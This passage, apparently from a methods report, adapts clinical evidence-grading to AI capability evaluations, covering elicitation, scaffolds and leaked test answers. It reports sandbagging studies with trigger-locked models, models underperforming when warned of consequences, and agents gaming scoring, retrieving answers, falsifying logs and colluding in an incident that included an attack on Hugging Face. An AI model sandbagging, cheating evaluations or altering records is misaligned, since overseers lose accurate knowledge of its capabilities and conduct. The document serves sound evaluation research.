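When evaluators count refusals as failures, the score can understate what the model is able to do. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 60 right (invented figures). Its score is 30%, but without refusals it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the refused questions the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore wants reports to state how many samples were affected by refusals. Some refusals look like ordinary failures, so evaluators also have to read the transcripts.

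Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that prompting does not. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested this on language models that researchers had trained to hide a known ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability by other means. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough to recover it. Steering, in which researchers adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the models built to be most resistant. An evaluator who had relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models lacked the ability.

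Whether a lack of fine-tuning biases a result depends partly on the attacker. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights they have downloaded, but someone who uses a model through a company's website usually can't. Evaluators have another reason to fine-tune, though, because it is the best available check on whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

### Deliberate underperformance

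*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that were deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models. Two, code-named Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were benign, although two had unusual behaviors designed to confuse the auditors. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

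The auditors classified one model in five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and they concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar's deliberate errors looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The probe results did suggest that Cedar was sandbagging, but the auditors found them hard to validate and gave them little weight.

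In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained models on one correct worked example from a test and measured how much their scores rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging went from 25% to 96%. They still classified only two models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to try this on the hacking test where Oak underperformed. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

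Benign models sometimes improved as well, in one case by 10 points, so a jump in score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This ambiguity is a smaller problem for rating evidence, because raters need to know what the model can do and can often leave open why its first score was low. A single example raised both sandbaggers above the performance that their hidden triggers unlocked.

But fine-tuning can also teach a model how to pass a particular test. Scores on a tic-tac-toe test rose to nearly 100% in most cases because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the winning game from its training example. Evaluators should therefore take training examples from tasks not used for the final score, and check that the two sets of tasks are different enough.

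The experiment was also small, with one team of auditors, and Cedar and Oak came from the same original model. The researchers had trained in the underperformance directly, so a model that sandbagged for reasons of its own might be harder to fix, though it might also be easier to catch if it wrote down its plan. Training a model not to refuse did nothing to restore the sandbaggers' performance, and training on a different test did not work against selective sandbagging. Evaluators therefore seem to need a correct example of the task being tested. Such an example could be hard to get for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and harder for a threshold like CB-2, where few people could write one.

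### Models that recognise a test

A model may also change its behaviour because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but its reasoning in 52% of those samples contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to underperform deliberately, or it may have answered correctly because it suspected a test.

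In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model believes that kind of warning. They gave Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights, ordinary data-analysis questions. Some came with a note that described the questions as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities and high scores as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The researchers had also instructed Kimi to pursue a goal and conceal it, which gave it a motive to look weak.

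Kimi sandbagged on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. When it answered honestly despite the note, it had often doubted that the note was true. The researchers then fine-tuned it on invented documents that presented the test and its consequences as real. Sandbagging rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

Kimi never sandbagged without the note, so its score fell because of its beliefs about the test, not because it lost ability. The experiment also makes the GPT-5.5 result less reassuring, since a model may answer honestly only because it distrusts the warning. It does not measure how common sandbagging is. Haroen and colleagues had first looked for models that would conceal bad behaviour without being told to, and none of the 13 they tried did so reliably. Their method also cannot rule out sandbagging, since a negative result may only mean that the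 fine-tuning failed to change the model's beliefs.

Raters therefore have no good reason to presume that a low score is deliberate. But if nobody has checked for deliberate underperformance, they should be less certain of a claim that the model lacks a capability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so a transcript in which the model never mentions a test is weak reassurance.

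### Signalling questions for elicitation

AISI standardised its elicitation experiments so that its teams could compare results. Its checklist has three parts:

- Scientific rigour: researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, choose a specific type of analysis and keep test data from leaking into their tuning.
- Knowledge sharing: they use common formats and report failures as well as successes.
- Craftsmanship: they fix glaring faults, make sure the model uses its tools properly and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

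AISI treats some of the craft as evolving norms, so competent evaluators may still disagree about whether a model had a fair test.

The International Network's guidance, which draws on AISI's protocol, is more specific about keeping data separate. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the items reserved for the final score until they have finished tuning. The absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, and a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

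Clinical tools for assessing bias use signalling questions, short factual questions whose answers lead to an overall judgment. The table below lists proposed questions for elicitation, based on these two documents, OpenAI's recommendations and the sandbagging experiments.

| Signalling question | Evidence for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did the evaluators adapt the prompts and scaffold to this model? | A record of what they tried, on tasks kept apart from the final ones |
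| Did the model have working tools and proper hosting? | Logs without repeated technical failures, and early results in line with published scores |
| Was the computing budget large enough? | A score that had levelled off, or a budget that matched the named attacker's |
| Was the score free of important losses from refusals? | Few refusals in the logs, or a test of a version that does not refuse |
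| If the attacker could fine-tune the model, did the evaluators do so? | Results after training on separate tasks of the same kind |
| Did the evaluators check for sandbagging and test recognition? | Results after training on correct examples, and a count of samples in which the model mentioned a test |

Each question has two steps, following a clinical tool that Guyatt and colleagues describe. Raters ask whether the evaluators took the precaution and, if not, whether the omission could have changed the result. For example, failing to blind patients normally makes a trial suspect, but not when the patients are newborn babies. Similarly, testing a version of the model with safeguards doesn't matter if the logs contain no refusals.

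Reviewers also have to decide how many problems make a study high-risk. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two reasonable. For inability claims, one should be enough, because good work elsewhere cannot compensate for it. For example, a model that refuses every question scores zero even with a good scaffold.

If a report does not answer a question, raters should treat the answer as "no". This rule is harsh and would put many published evaluations at high risk of bias, but the developer or evaluator usually has the missing information and could publish it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, similarly expect a developer who argues that a model lacks a capability to provide evidence that the evaluation followed best practice.

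The answers apply to a specific claim, not to a whole study. AISI's runs with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens are at high risk of bias for the claim that a model cannot complete a ten-hour hacking task, but the cap is no reason to doubt the claim that it can complete a one-hour task.

Since an inability claim already starts at low certainty, it falls to very low if high-risk studies make up most of the evidence.

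### Combining strong and weak studies

In Core GRADE, the effect of studies at high risk of bias on the certainty rating depends on their weight in the pooled result. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that these studies dominate when they carry more than 65% of the weight, or possibly from 55%. Reviewers then normally pool all the studies and lower the certainty rating. For example, in a review of programmes to get young children to eat more vegetables, high-risk trials carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers lowered their rating.

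If the low-risk studies carry at least 35% to 45% of the weight, reviewers compare their results with those of the high-risk studies. When the results differ substantially, reviewers rely on the low-risk studies alone, as in the review of corticosteroids and hospital stays. When the results are similar, they keep all the studies and do not lower certainty, because the flaws seem to have had little effect on the results. In one review, premature babies given colostrum reached full feeding 4.19 days sooner in low-risk trials and 3.47 days sooner in high-risk ones, so the reviewers used both groups of trials.

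Most of this carries over to AI models. If a thorough evaluation and a quick one give nearly the same score, the shortcuts probably made little difference. But the rule about dominance can go wrong. In an invented example, a model solves 11% of a set of hacking tasks in each of four quick evaluations and 35% in one thorough evaluation, and all five have equal weight. Because the quick evaluations carry 80% of the weight, Core GRADE's rule would pool all five results and give a score of about 16%, with lower certainty. If the decision threshold is 30%, the pooled score would suggest that the model falls below it, even though the model exceeded it in the thorough evaluation.

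Pooling makes sense when errors can go in either direction. Weak elicitation pushes scores down, so an average that includes weakly elicited scores falls below the best result. The adapted method therefore needs an exception to Core GRADE's rule. If a thorough evaluation gives a higher score, raters use that score whatever its weight, provided it is precise enough and unaffected by leaked answers or cheating. Otherwise, they follow Core GRADE's rule.

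### Limits on the search for a model's best performance

Evaluators cannot try every prompt and scaffold, so they can never fully prove the assumption of adequate elicitation that Barnett and Thiergart identify. If an inability claim required proof that no better elicitation method exists, its certainty would always be rated very low, and a regulator could not use the rating to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one.

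One option is to limit the claim to a specific kind of attacker, as Goemans and colleagues do in their template for arguing that a model does not create unacceptable hacking risks. One of their examples concerns whether a model would let someone without technical expertise attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. To test such a claim, the evaluator needs to try only the elicitation methods that person could use. AISI similarly considers an attacker's skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing resources.

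Evaluators can then base the number of attempts on the attacker's budget. Suppose the invented criminal group from the earlier example, which had $10,000 for computing, pays $50 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time. One success costs $2,500 on average, a quarter of the group's budget. An evaluator who made ten independent attempts would see no success about 82% of the time (0.98^10). With 200 attempts, which would use the group's whole budget, the chance of missing the capability falls to about 2% (0.98^200). Raters count attempts that the attacker could afford as part of elicitation. If evaluators repeat the whole test only to estimate the success rate more accurately, raters consider that under imprecision.

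However, the same money buys more computation as prices fall, so an evaluation that matched a criminal group's budget in January may have used less computation than the group can buy by December. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety argument may need to account for changes further in the future if the developer publishes the model's weights.

The other response is to add a safety margin. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model scores 20% with 10 million tokens and has been gaining 5 points with each doubling (invented figures). An attacker with 100 million tokens has about 3.3 more doublings, so the projected score is about 37%. That is too close to a decision threshold of 40%, but if the threshold is 80%, even a much better scaffold might not close the gap. In that case, raters could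 consider the one-level increase proposed earlier for models that fall far short, as long as the evaluation had a low risk of bias.

The projection assumes that the trend continues and that the model is performing as well as it can. AISI's samples were also too small to estimate success rates precisely. A sandbagging model might have a low, flat curve that looks like a real plateau, so evaluators should check for sandbagging before they calculate a margin.

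AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show why such caution is useful. The model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, but AISI did not conclude that it was bad at such attacks. The model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first, and its performance on AISI's practice networks was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version completed both of AISI's practice networks. A firm claim of inability would soon have been out of date, though the later success does not prove that the earlier version could have done the same.

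Neither reply works as well for a model that might cause harm on its own, because evaluators have no outside attacker's budget to match and the model may have a reason to hide what it can do. Raters should give no more than low certainty to a claim that such a model lacks a capability until sandbagging checks have worked on models that nobody trained or instructed to underperform.

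## Risk of bias from leaked answers and cheating

A model can also score higher than it should because it learned the answers in training, found them during the test, or exploited the program that marks its work, or because the marking was wrong. Raters need to separate these four causes because a check that detects one can miss another.

| Route | Example | Main checks | What the checks can miss |
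|---|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | The model recites a published answer | Fresh or rewritten items, date cut-offs, marker strings | Small leaks, and copies without the marker |
| Answers found during the test | The agent downloads a walkthrough | Limits on internet access, transcript review | Answers left inside the test environment |
| Exploited scoring | The agent passes the tests without doing the task | Hidden extra tests, transcript review | Tricks that reviewers did not think to look for |
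| Faulty grading | The tests accept an incomplete answer | Expert audit of tasks and tests | Faults in tasks outside the audit |

The second and third routes are both forms of cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), describe cases from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. They count a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

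### How a leak changes the result

Suppose 40 of a test's 200 items have leaked into a model's training data, and the model solves 95% of the leaked items and 50% of the rest. It solves 38 + 80 = 118 items and scores 59%. If the leaked items are as hard as the others, it would have scored about 50% without the leak.

inflation = share of items leaked × (success rate on leaked items − success rate on the rest)

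Here that is 0.20 × (95 − 50), or 9 percentage points. Whether those points matter depends on the decision threshold.

| Decision threshold | Reported score (59%) | Corrected score (50%) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Above | Above | The capability claim survives |
| 55% | Above | Below | The leak produces a false capability claim |
| 70% | Below | Below | The model falls short either way |

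With a threshold of 55%, 23 leaked items would have been enough to produce the false claim.

Raters who know which items leaked can drop them and use the corrected score without lowering certainty. But if the leaked items might be unusually easy or hard, the model might have solved anywhere from none to all 40 of them without the leak. The right score is then between 40% and 60%, and the leak matters only if the threshold lies in that range.

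### Answers in the training data

Raters often suspect a leak without knowing its size. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software, is a well-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description never mentioned, yet the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it.

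OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test.

Such questioning can prove that a model was trained on an item, but it does not measure how much this raised the score. A model may also have learned from an item without being able to reproduce it.

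Testing the model on new items measures the effect of leaked answers more directly. In the invented example, the model should score about 50% on 200 new items of equal difficulty, against 59% on the old ones. But with so few items, the 95% confidence interval for that 9-point gap runs from about −1 to 19 points, so a leak large enough to produce a false claim could be mistaken for chance. Evaluators can reduce the noise by rewriting each old item and comparing the model's results on the two versions, although a light rewrite may leave the answer recognisable.

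Date cut-offs limit a test to items written after the model's training ended. This rules out a leak through training, but as CAISI points out, an agent with internet access may still find the answers during the test. Marker strings, also called canary strings, are unique pieces of text in the test files that help developers exclude those files from training data. They don't help with copies that lack the string, such as the original bug fixes used in SWE-bench, which were public before the test existed. OpenAI also recommends password protection and is investing in privately written tests.

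### Answers found during the test

CAISI used an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs for cheating, and people confirmed the successful cases. On Cybench's 40 hacking tasks, the tool found that GPT-5 had used answers from the internet to solve tasks three times and o3 had done so once. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code that contained the fix. Even if the tool missed some cases, cheating probably had only a small effect on the scores.

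Later figures are much higher. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test. An auditor model judged that 63% of the successes had retrieved a known fix. In another case, the evaluator Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts many AI models and tests.

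Real attackers can also use the internet, so evaluators cannot treat every search as cheating. Looking up software documentation is realistic, but looking up the solution to a practice puzzle is not, because nobody has published a walkthrough for a real attacker's target. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites.

Blocking internet access does not stop a model from finding an answer that is already in the test environment. CAISI once left a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and agents found it. The scaffold can also leak test items. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found real test items among the worked examples in an official scaffold for TAU-bench, another agent benchmark. A search of the model's training data would not have revealed that leak.

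### Exploited scoring and faulty grading

In CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through a specified software flaw, and the scoring program checks whether the attack had the right effect. In one task, the flaw should have sent the server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding, and passed. CAISI found several models using such shortcuts on its private 15-task version of the test.

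CAISI's new instructions require the agent to use the specified flaw, and any other route counts as a failure. Clear rules make marking fairer, but they may not stop cheating. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model exploited the scoring in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods the task's designer likely intended. Evaluators therefore have to enforce the rules, for example with extra tests that the agent cannot see.

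Faulty grading can make scores too high or too low. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least 59.4% had serious faults, most of which lowered scores by causing the tests to reject correct work. These faults also help explain how OpenAI noticed the leak, since a model could hardly pass some of those tests without inside knowledge.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem human reviewers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. An automated review found this problem in 4.1%. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that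 passes 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the whole test.

In medicine, it matters little whether the people who record deaths know which patients had the drug, because a death is hard to misjudge. Guyatt and colleagues therefore allow the same trial to have a low risk of bias for deaths and a high risk for subjective outcomes. Checking whether an agent has submitted the secret string in a hacking test is similarly objective, but an agent can sometimes get the string without hacking anything. The score can then give the wrong impression of the agent's skill even though the program marked the string correctly.

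### Transcript review

A transcript records what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what they returned. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a pass or fail result alone cannot reveal whether the agent took a shortcut or the test was faulty. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) reviews Cybench transcripts for such problems before interpreting any scores.

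Reviewing transcripts can reveal scores that are too high or too low. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. None was short enough to suggest a lucky first guess or broken grading. However, one model refused to engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, which made its score too low.

AISI later looked specifically for cheating, using an AI monitor that read the models' actions and reasoning. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they described their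 cheating as wrong less than half the time. Many did not mention it in their written reasoning either.

CAISI's monitor became more reliable when it could compare the agent's route with the intended solution. AISI also has people review transcripts before it publishes capability results. It knows of no successful cheating in those results, but acknowledges that it can't guarantee there was none.

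An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 exposed further limits. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages and files. Many worked together on ways to cheat the scoring, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

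The agents found a way to produce the correct secret strings without completing the tasks. They believed that scoring would also check their transcripts for the intended method. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the strings alone could have earned a pass. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of the record. Evaluators should therefore keep logs where agents cannot alter them.

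Communication between agents also makes their attempts dependent on each other, so statistics such as the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts are no longer easy to calculate.

Evaluators can include impossible tasks on purpose to detect cheating or faulty grading, since any pass must come from one or the other. In a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, some leading models cheated on most such tasks. But evaluators need secure systems before they try this. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, the model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure through an outside service.

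### Effects on capability and inability claims

Leaked answers and successful cheating raise scores, so they weaken claims that a model has a capability but usually strengthen claims that it lacks one, as with the 70% threshold in the example above.

When a model cheats instead of attempting a task honestly, marking the attempt as a failure does not tell evaluators whether the model could have done the task properly. METR (2026) had this problem when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating.

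| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

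The proposed adaptation counts attempts that involve cheating in the way least favourable to the claim. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats successfully 30 times, tries to cheat and fails 10 times, and fails honestly 20 times. A capability claim has to rest on the honest success rate of 40%. An inability claim has to allow for a success rate of 80%, because the model might have succeeded honestly in all 40 attempts where it cheated or tried to. If the threshold lies between 40% and 80%, evaluators need to close the loophole and run the test again.

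Discarding every attempt in which the model cheated would leave 40 successes in 60 attempts, or 67%. That figure is fair only if the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones. Rogero cites evidence that some models cheat mainly when a task is hard, in which case discarding those attempts overstates the model's capability.

### Signalling questions for test integrity

These proposed questions draw on the cases above and on the practices that CAISI recommends.

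| Signalling question | Evidence for a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Were the items and answers new to the model? | Privately written items, or similar scores on enough fresh ones |
| Were the answers out of reach during the test? | Records of internet use, and a search of the scaffold and environment for answers |
| Did a pass require the intended skill? | Hidden extra tests, or a reviewer who confirmed the agent's route |
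| Did experts check the tasks and grading? | A working solution for each task, and an audit of both passes and failures |
| Did someone review the transcripts for cheating? | A stated method, an estimate of missed cases, and logs that agents could not alter |
| Did the report explain how it counted cheating? | Scores with cheating counted as failure and as success |

As with elicitation, raters treat a missing answer as "no" and then ask whether the problem could have changed the result. If at most 10 of the 200 items in the earlier example could have leaked, counting those items as wrong would lower the score from 59% to no less than 54%, so the leak would be no reason to doubt a claim with a threshold of 50%.

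A single "no" puts a study at high risk of bias for a capability claim if the problem could explain why the score exceeded the threshold. Raters lower certainty by one level if most of the evidence comes from such studies and they cannot correct the scores, or by two levels if most of the successes might be false, as in Cursor's audit.

### Cheating as evidence of a dangerous capability

An agent that breaks into the scoring system has not completed its task, but raters can treat the break-in as evidence for a separate claim, with its own target and rule for success. Like any verified success, it starts at high certainty for a narrow claim. The July incident is strong evidence that hundreds of agents working together can mount an attack on a real company. It is much weaker evidence about what a single agent can do, because METR found that the group reached milestones its members could not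 have reached alone. GPT-4o's flood of random data was also a real success, although the method was crude.

An attempt to cheat is much weaker evidence of capability than a success. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, and none of the agents' actions against real targets succeeded. In CAISI's analysis of guessing on Cybench, every model tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none guessed correctly. Such failures show what a model is inclined to do, but they are poor evidence that it could not succeed, because nobody was trying to get its best performance at cheating.

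Raters cannot use how often a model tries to cheat as a measure of its general ability. AISI found no clear relationship between the two, and Rogero's survey of other studies found mixed results.

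## Inconsistency between scaffolds

Two careful evaluators can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores because they used different scaffolds. Inconsistency is GRADE's term for such differences when nobody can explain them. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for deciding when a disagreement should lower certainty.

### The Core GRADE procedure

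Reviewers begin before they see any results. They write down a few possible explanations for disagreement, ideally no more than three, and predict a direction for each. It is not enough to suspect that age matters. They have to predict, for example, that older patients will benefit more. They then work through these steps:

1. Compare the studies' best estimates and the overlap of their confidence intervals. Unless the estimates differ by an important amount and the intervals overlap little, leave certainty alone.
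2. Check where the estimates fall relative to the threshold. If most are on one side, leave certainty alone.
3. If a substantial share fall on each side, test the explanations. If one is credible, split the evidence and rate each group separately.
4. If none is credible, keep the evidence together and lower certainty, almost always by one level.

A review of 13 trials of pain-relieving injections after knee replacement shows why the threshold matters. The injections reduced pain by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale, and 12 of the 13 trials favoured them, so reviewers had no reason to doubt that they reduce pain. But if patients only care about reductions of at least 10 points, five of the 13 trials fell short, so reviewers would be less certain that the injections reduce pain by an important amount.

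An explanation for inconsistent results is more credible if it rests on comparisons within the same study, if chance is unlikely to have produced the pattern, and if the reviewers tested few other explanations. In trials of beta blockers for heart failure, the risk of death fell by 18% for every five beats per minute that the drugs slowed the heart. The reviewers had planned this analysis and the p-value was 0.006, but they had tested 12 explanations and were comparing different trials. Guyatt and colleagues rate the explanation as moderately credible.

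### Why the I-squared statistic can mislead

Many reviewers summarise disagreement with I², the percentage of the variation between results that comes from real differences and not from chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q

k is the number of results. To get Q, reviewers take each result's distance from the pooled result, divide it by its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), square it, and add up the squares. If I² is negative, they report zero. The scores in this table are invented.

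| Scores with three scaffolds | Tasks per scaffold | Standard error (points) | I² | All on one side of a 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38%, 44%, 61% | 25 | 10 | 30% | No |
| 38%, 44%, 61% | 150 | 4 | 89% | No |
| 70%, 72%, 74% | 8,000 | 0.5 | 94% | Yes |

I² is highest in the last row, where the disagreement could not affect the decision. In the first row it is only 30%, and Guyatt and colleagues say that values below 30% rarely occur with serious inconsistency. But the scores in that row are 23 points apart, and I² is low only because 25 tasks are too few to rule out chance. In the knee review, I² was about 95% whichever threshold the reviewers chose, although the disagreement mattered for only one threshold.

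### One model with four scaffolds

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill useful for finding security flaws. An agent read the source code of a real program and had to write an input that would make the program take a particular path. In one version of the test, the agent could check how close its input had come. The table shows how often Qwen3.7-Max succeeded in that version, with one attempt at each of 60 tasks. The intervals are approximate and based on the number of passes.

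| Scaffold | Passed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30.0% | 20% to 42% |
| Qwen Coder | 13.3% | 7% to 24% |
| Codex | 1.7% | 0% to 9% |
| Terminus 2 | 0.0% | 0% to 6% |

Suppose the decision threshold is 10% (an invented figure). The best estimates differ by up to 30 percentage points, the highest interval does not overlap the lowest two, and two scaffolds fall on each side of the threshold. Raters would therefore consider their explanations for these differences.

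Neither of two explanations that reviewers might have predicted accounts for the differences between scaffolds, so Core GRADE's procedure would lower certainty by one level. The first is that a company's own scaffold suits its models best. Qwen Coder, the scaffold from the model's own company, beat Terminus 2, a general scaffold, but Anthropic's Claude Code beat both. The second is that agents do better in scaffolds where they work harder. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, made a median of 242.5 tool calls with Terminus 2 and 68 with its own company's scaffold, but it passed only 3.7% of tasks with Terminus 2 and 16.7% with its company's scaffold.

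Evaluators can run every scaffold on the same tasks, an advantage over most sets of clinical trials, so raters should compare scaffolds task by task. Each scaffold's separate interval includes the uncertainty from sampling easy or hard tasks, even though all the scaffolds were run on the same sample. Two intervals can therefore overlap widely even when one scaffold is consistently a little better.

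### METR's comparison

A score near zero may also mean that the scaffold was not working properly. METR had to check for this when it compared scaffolds in February 2026. METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, sees the result, and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Sceptics suspected that both scaffolds held models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds for their own models.

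METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements. To see how much the time horizons depend on chance, it used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a random sample from the results and recalculating the time horizons.

| Model | Specialised scaffold | General scaffold | Samples in which the specialised scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|
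| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and METR concluded that the specialised scaffolds made no huge difference for these models.

METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. Because Opus 4.5's results with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, METR reran that test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

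METR also read transcripts of tasks where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than the general scaffold. In some, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR re-scored them. METR does not describe a similar check of the general scaffolds' failures. If anything, this check favoured Claude Code and Codex, but they still did not outperform the general scaffolds.

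Other features of the test may have held Claude Code and Codex back. METR considered its versions of both scaffolds rough and thought that better prompts might help moderately. Both scaffolds are designed mostly for people who check in on the agent's work, but METR's agents worked alone. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. In one task with a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that did not print the answers.

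Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR therefore probably compared each specialised scaffold with the better general scaffold for that model. An evaluator who used the same general scaffold for both models might have found a larger advantage for Claude Code or Codex.

### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

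The 50.7% figure means that the best estimate of the difference is close to zero, but it doesn't measure how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose one study finds that Claude Code's time horizon is between 0.95 and 1.05 times ReAct's, and another finds that it is between 0.5 and 2 times ReAct's (invented figures). Claude Code would beat ReAct in about half the bootstrap samples in both studies, but only the first would show that the two scaffolds give similar time horizons.

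The GPT-5 result is some evidence that the scaffolds disagree, because Triframe beat Codex in 85.5% of the samples. If those samples follow a bell curve, the estimated difference is about 1.1 standard errors in Triframe's favour, with a 95% interval from 3.0 standard errors in Triframe's favour to 0.9 in Codex's.

To show that two scaffolds agree, raters have to decide in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then check that the whole interval for the difference is within that margin. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's own scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 points worse with Anthropic's scaffold (interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better with OpenAI's (−4.4 to +6.9). Both pairs of scaffolds agree if the margin is 10 points, but neither has been shown to agree if it is 5.

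A scaffold's effect can differ greatly between groups of tasks even when the interval for its average effect is narrow and around zero. Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse with Anthropic's scaffold on 61 tasks from software projects but 23.7 points better on 19 tasks from programming contests, and these differences nearly cancelled out. Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test before raters can use it to split the evidence.

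### Larger gaps in hacking tests

Most later studies of programming also found small average differences. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. However, some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others, which would matter to an attacker with a limited budget.

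In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in results and the choice of task for 32%. But one of the three models, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one scaffold than with the other two. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between scaffolds. That analysis assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on every model, so it could not detect one that helps some models and hurts others.

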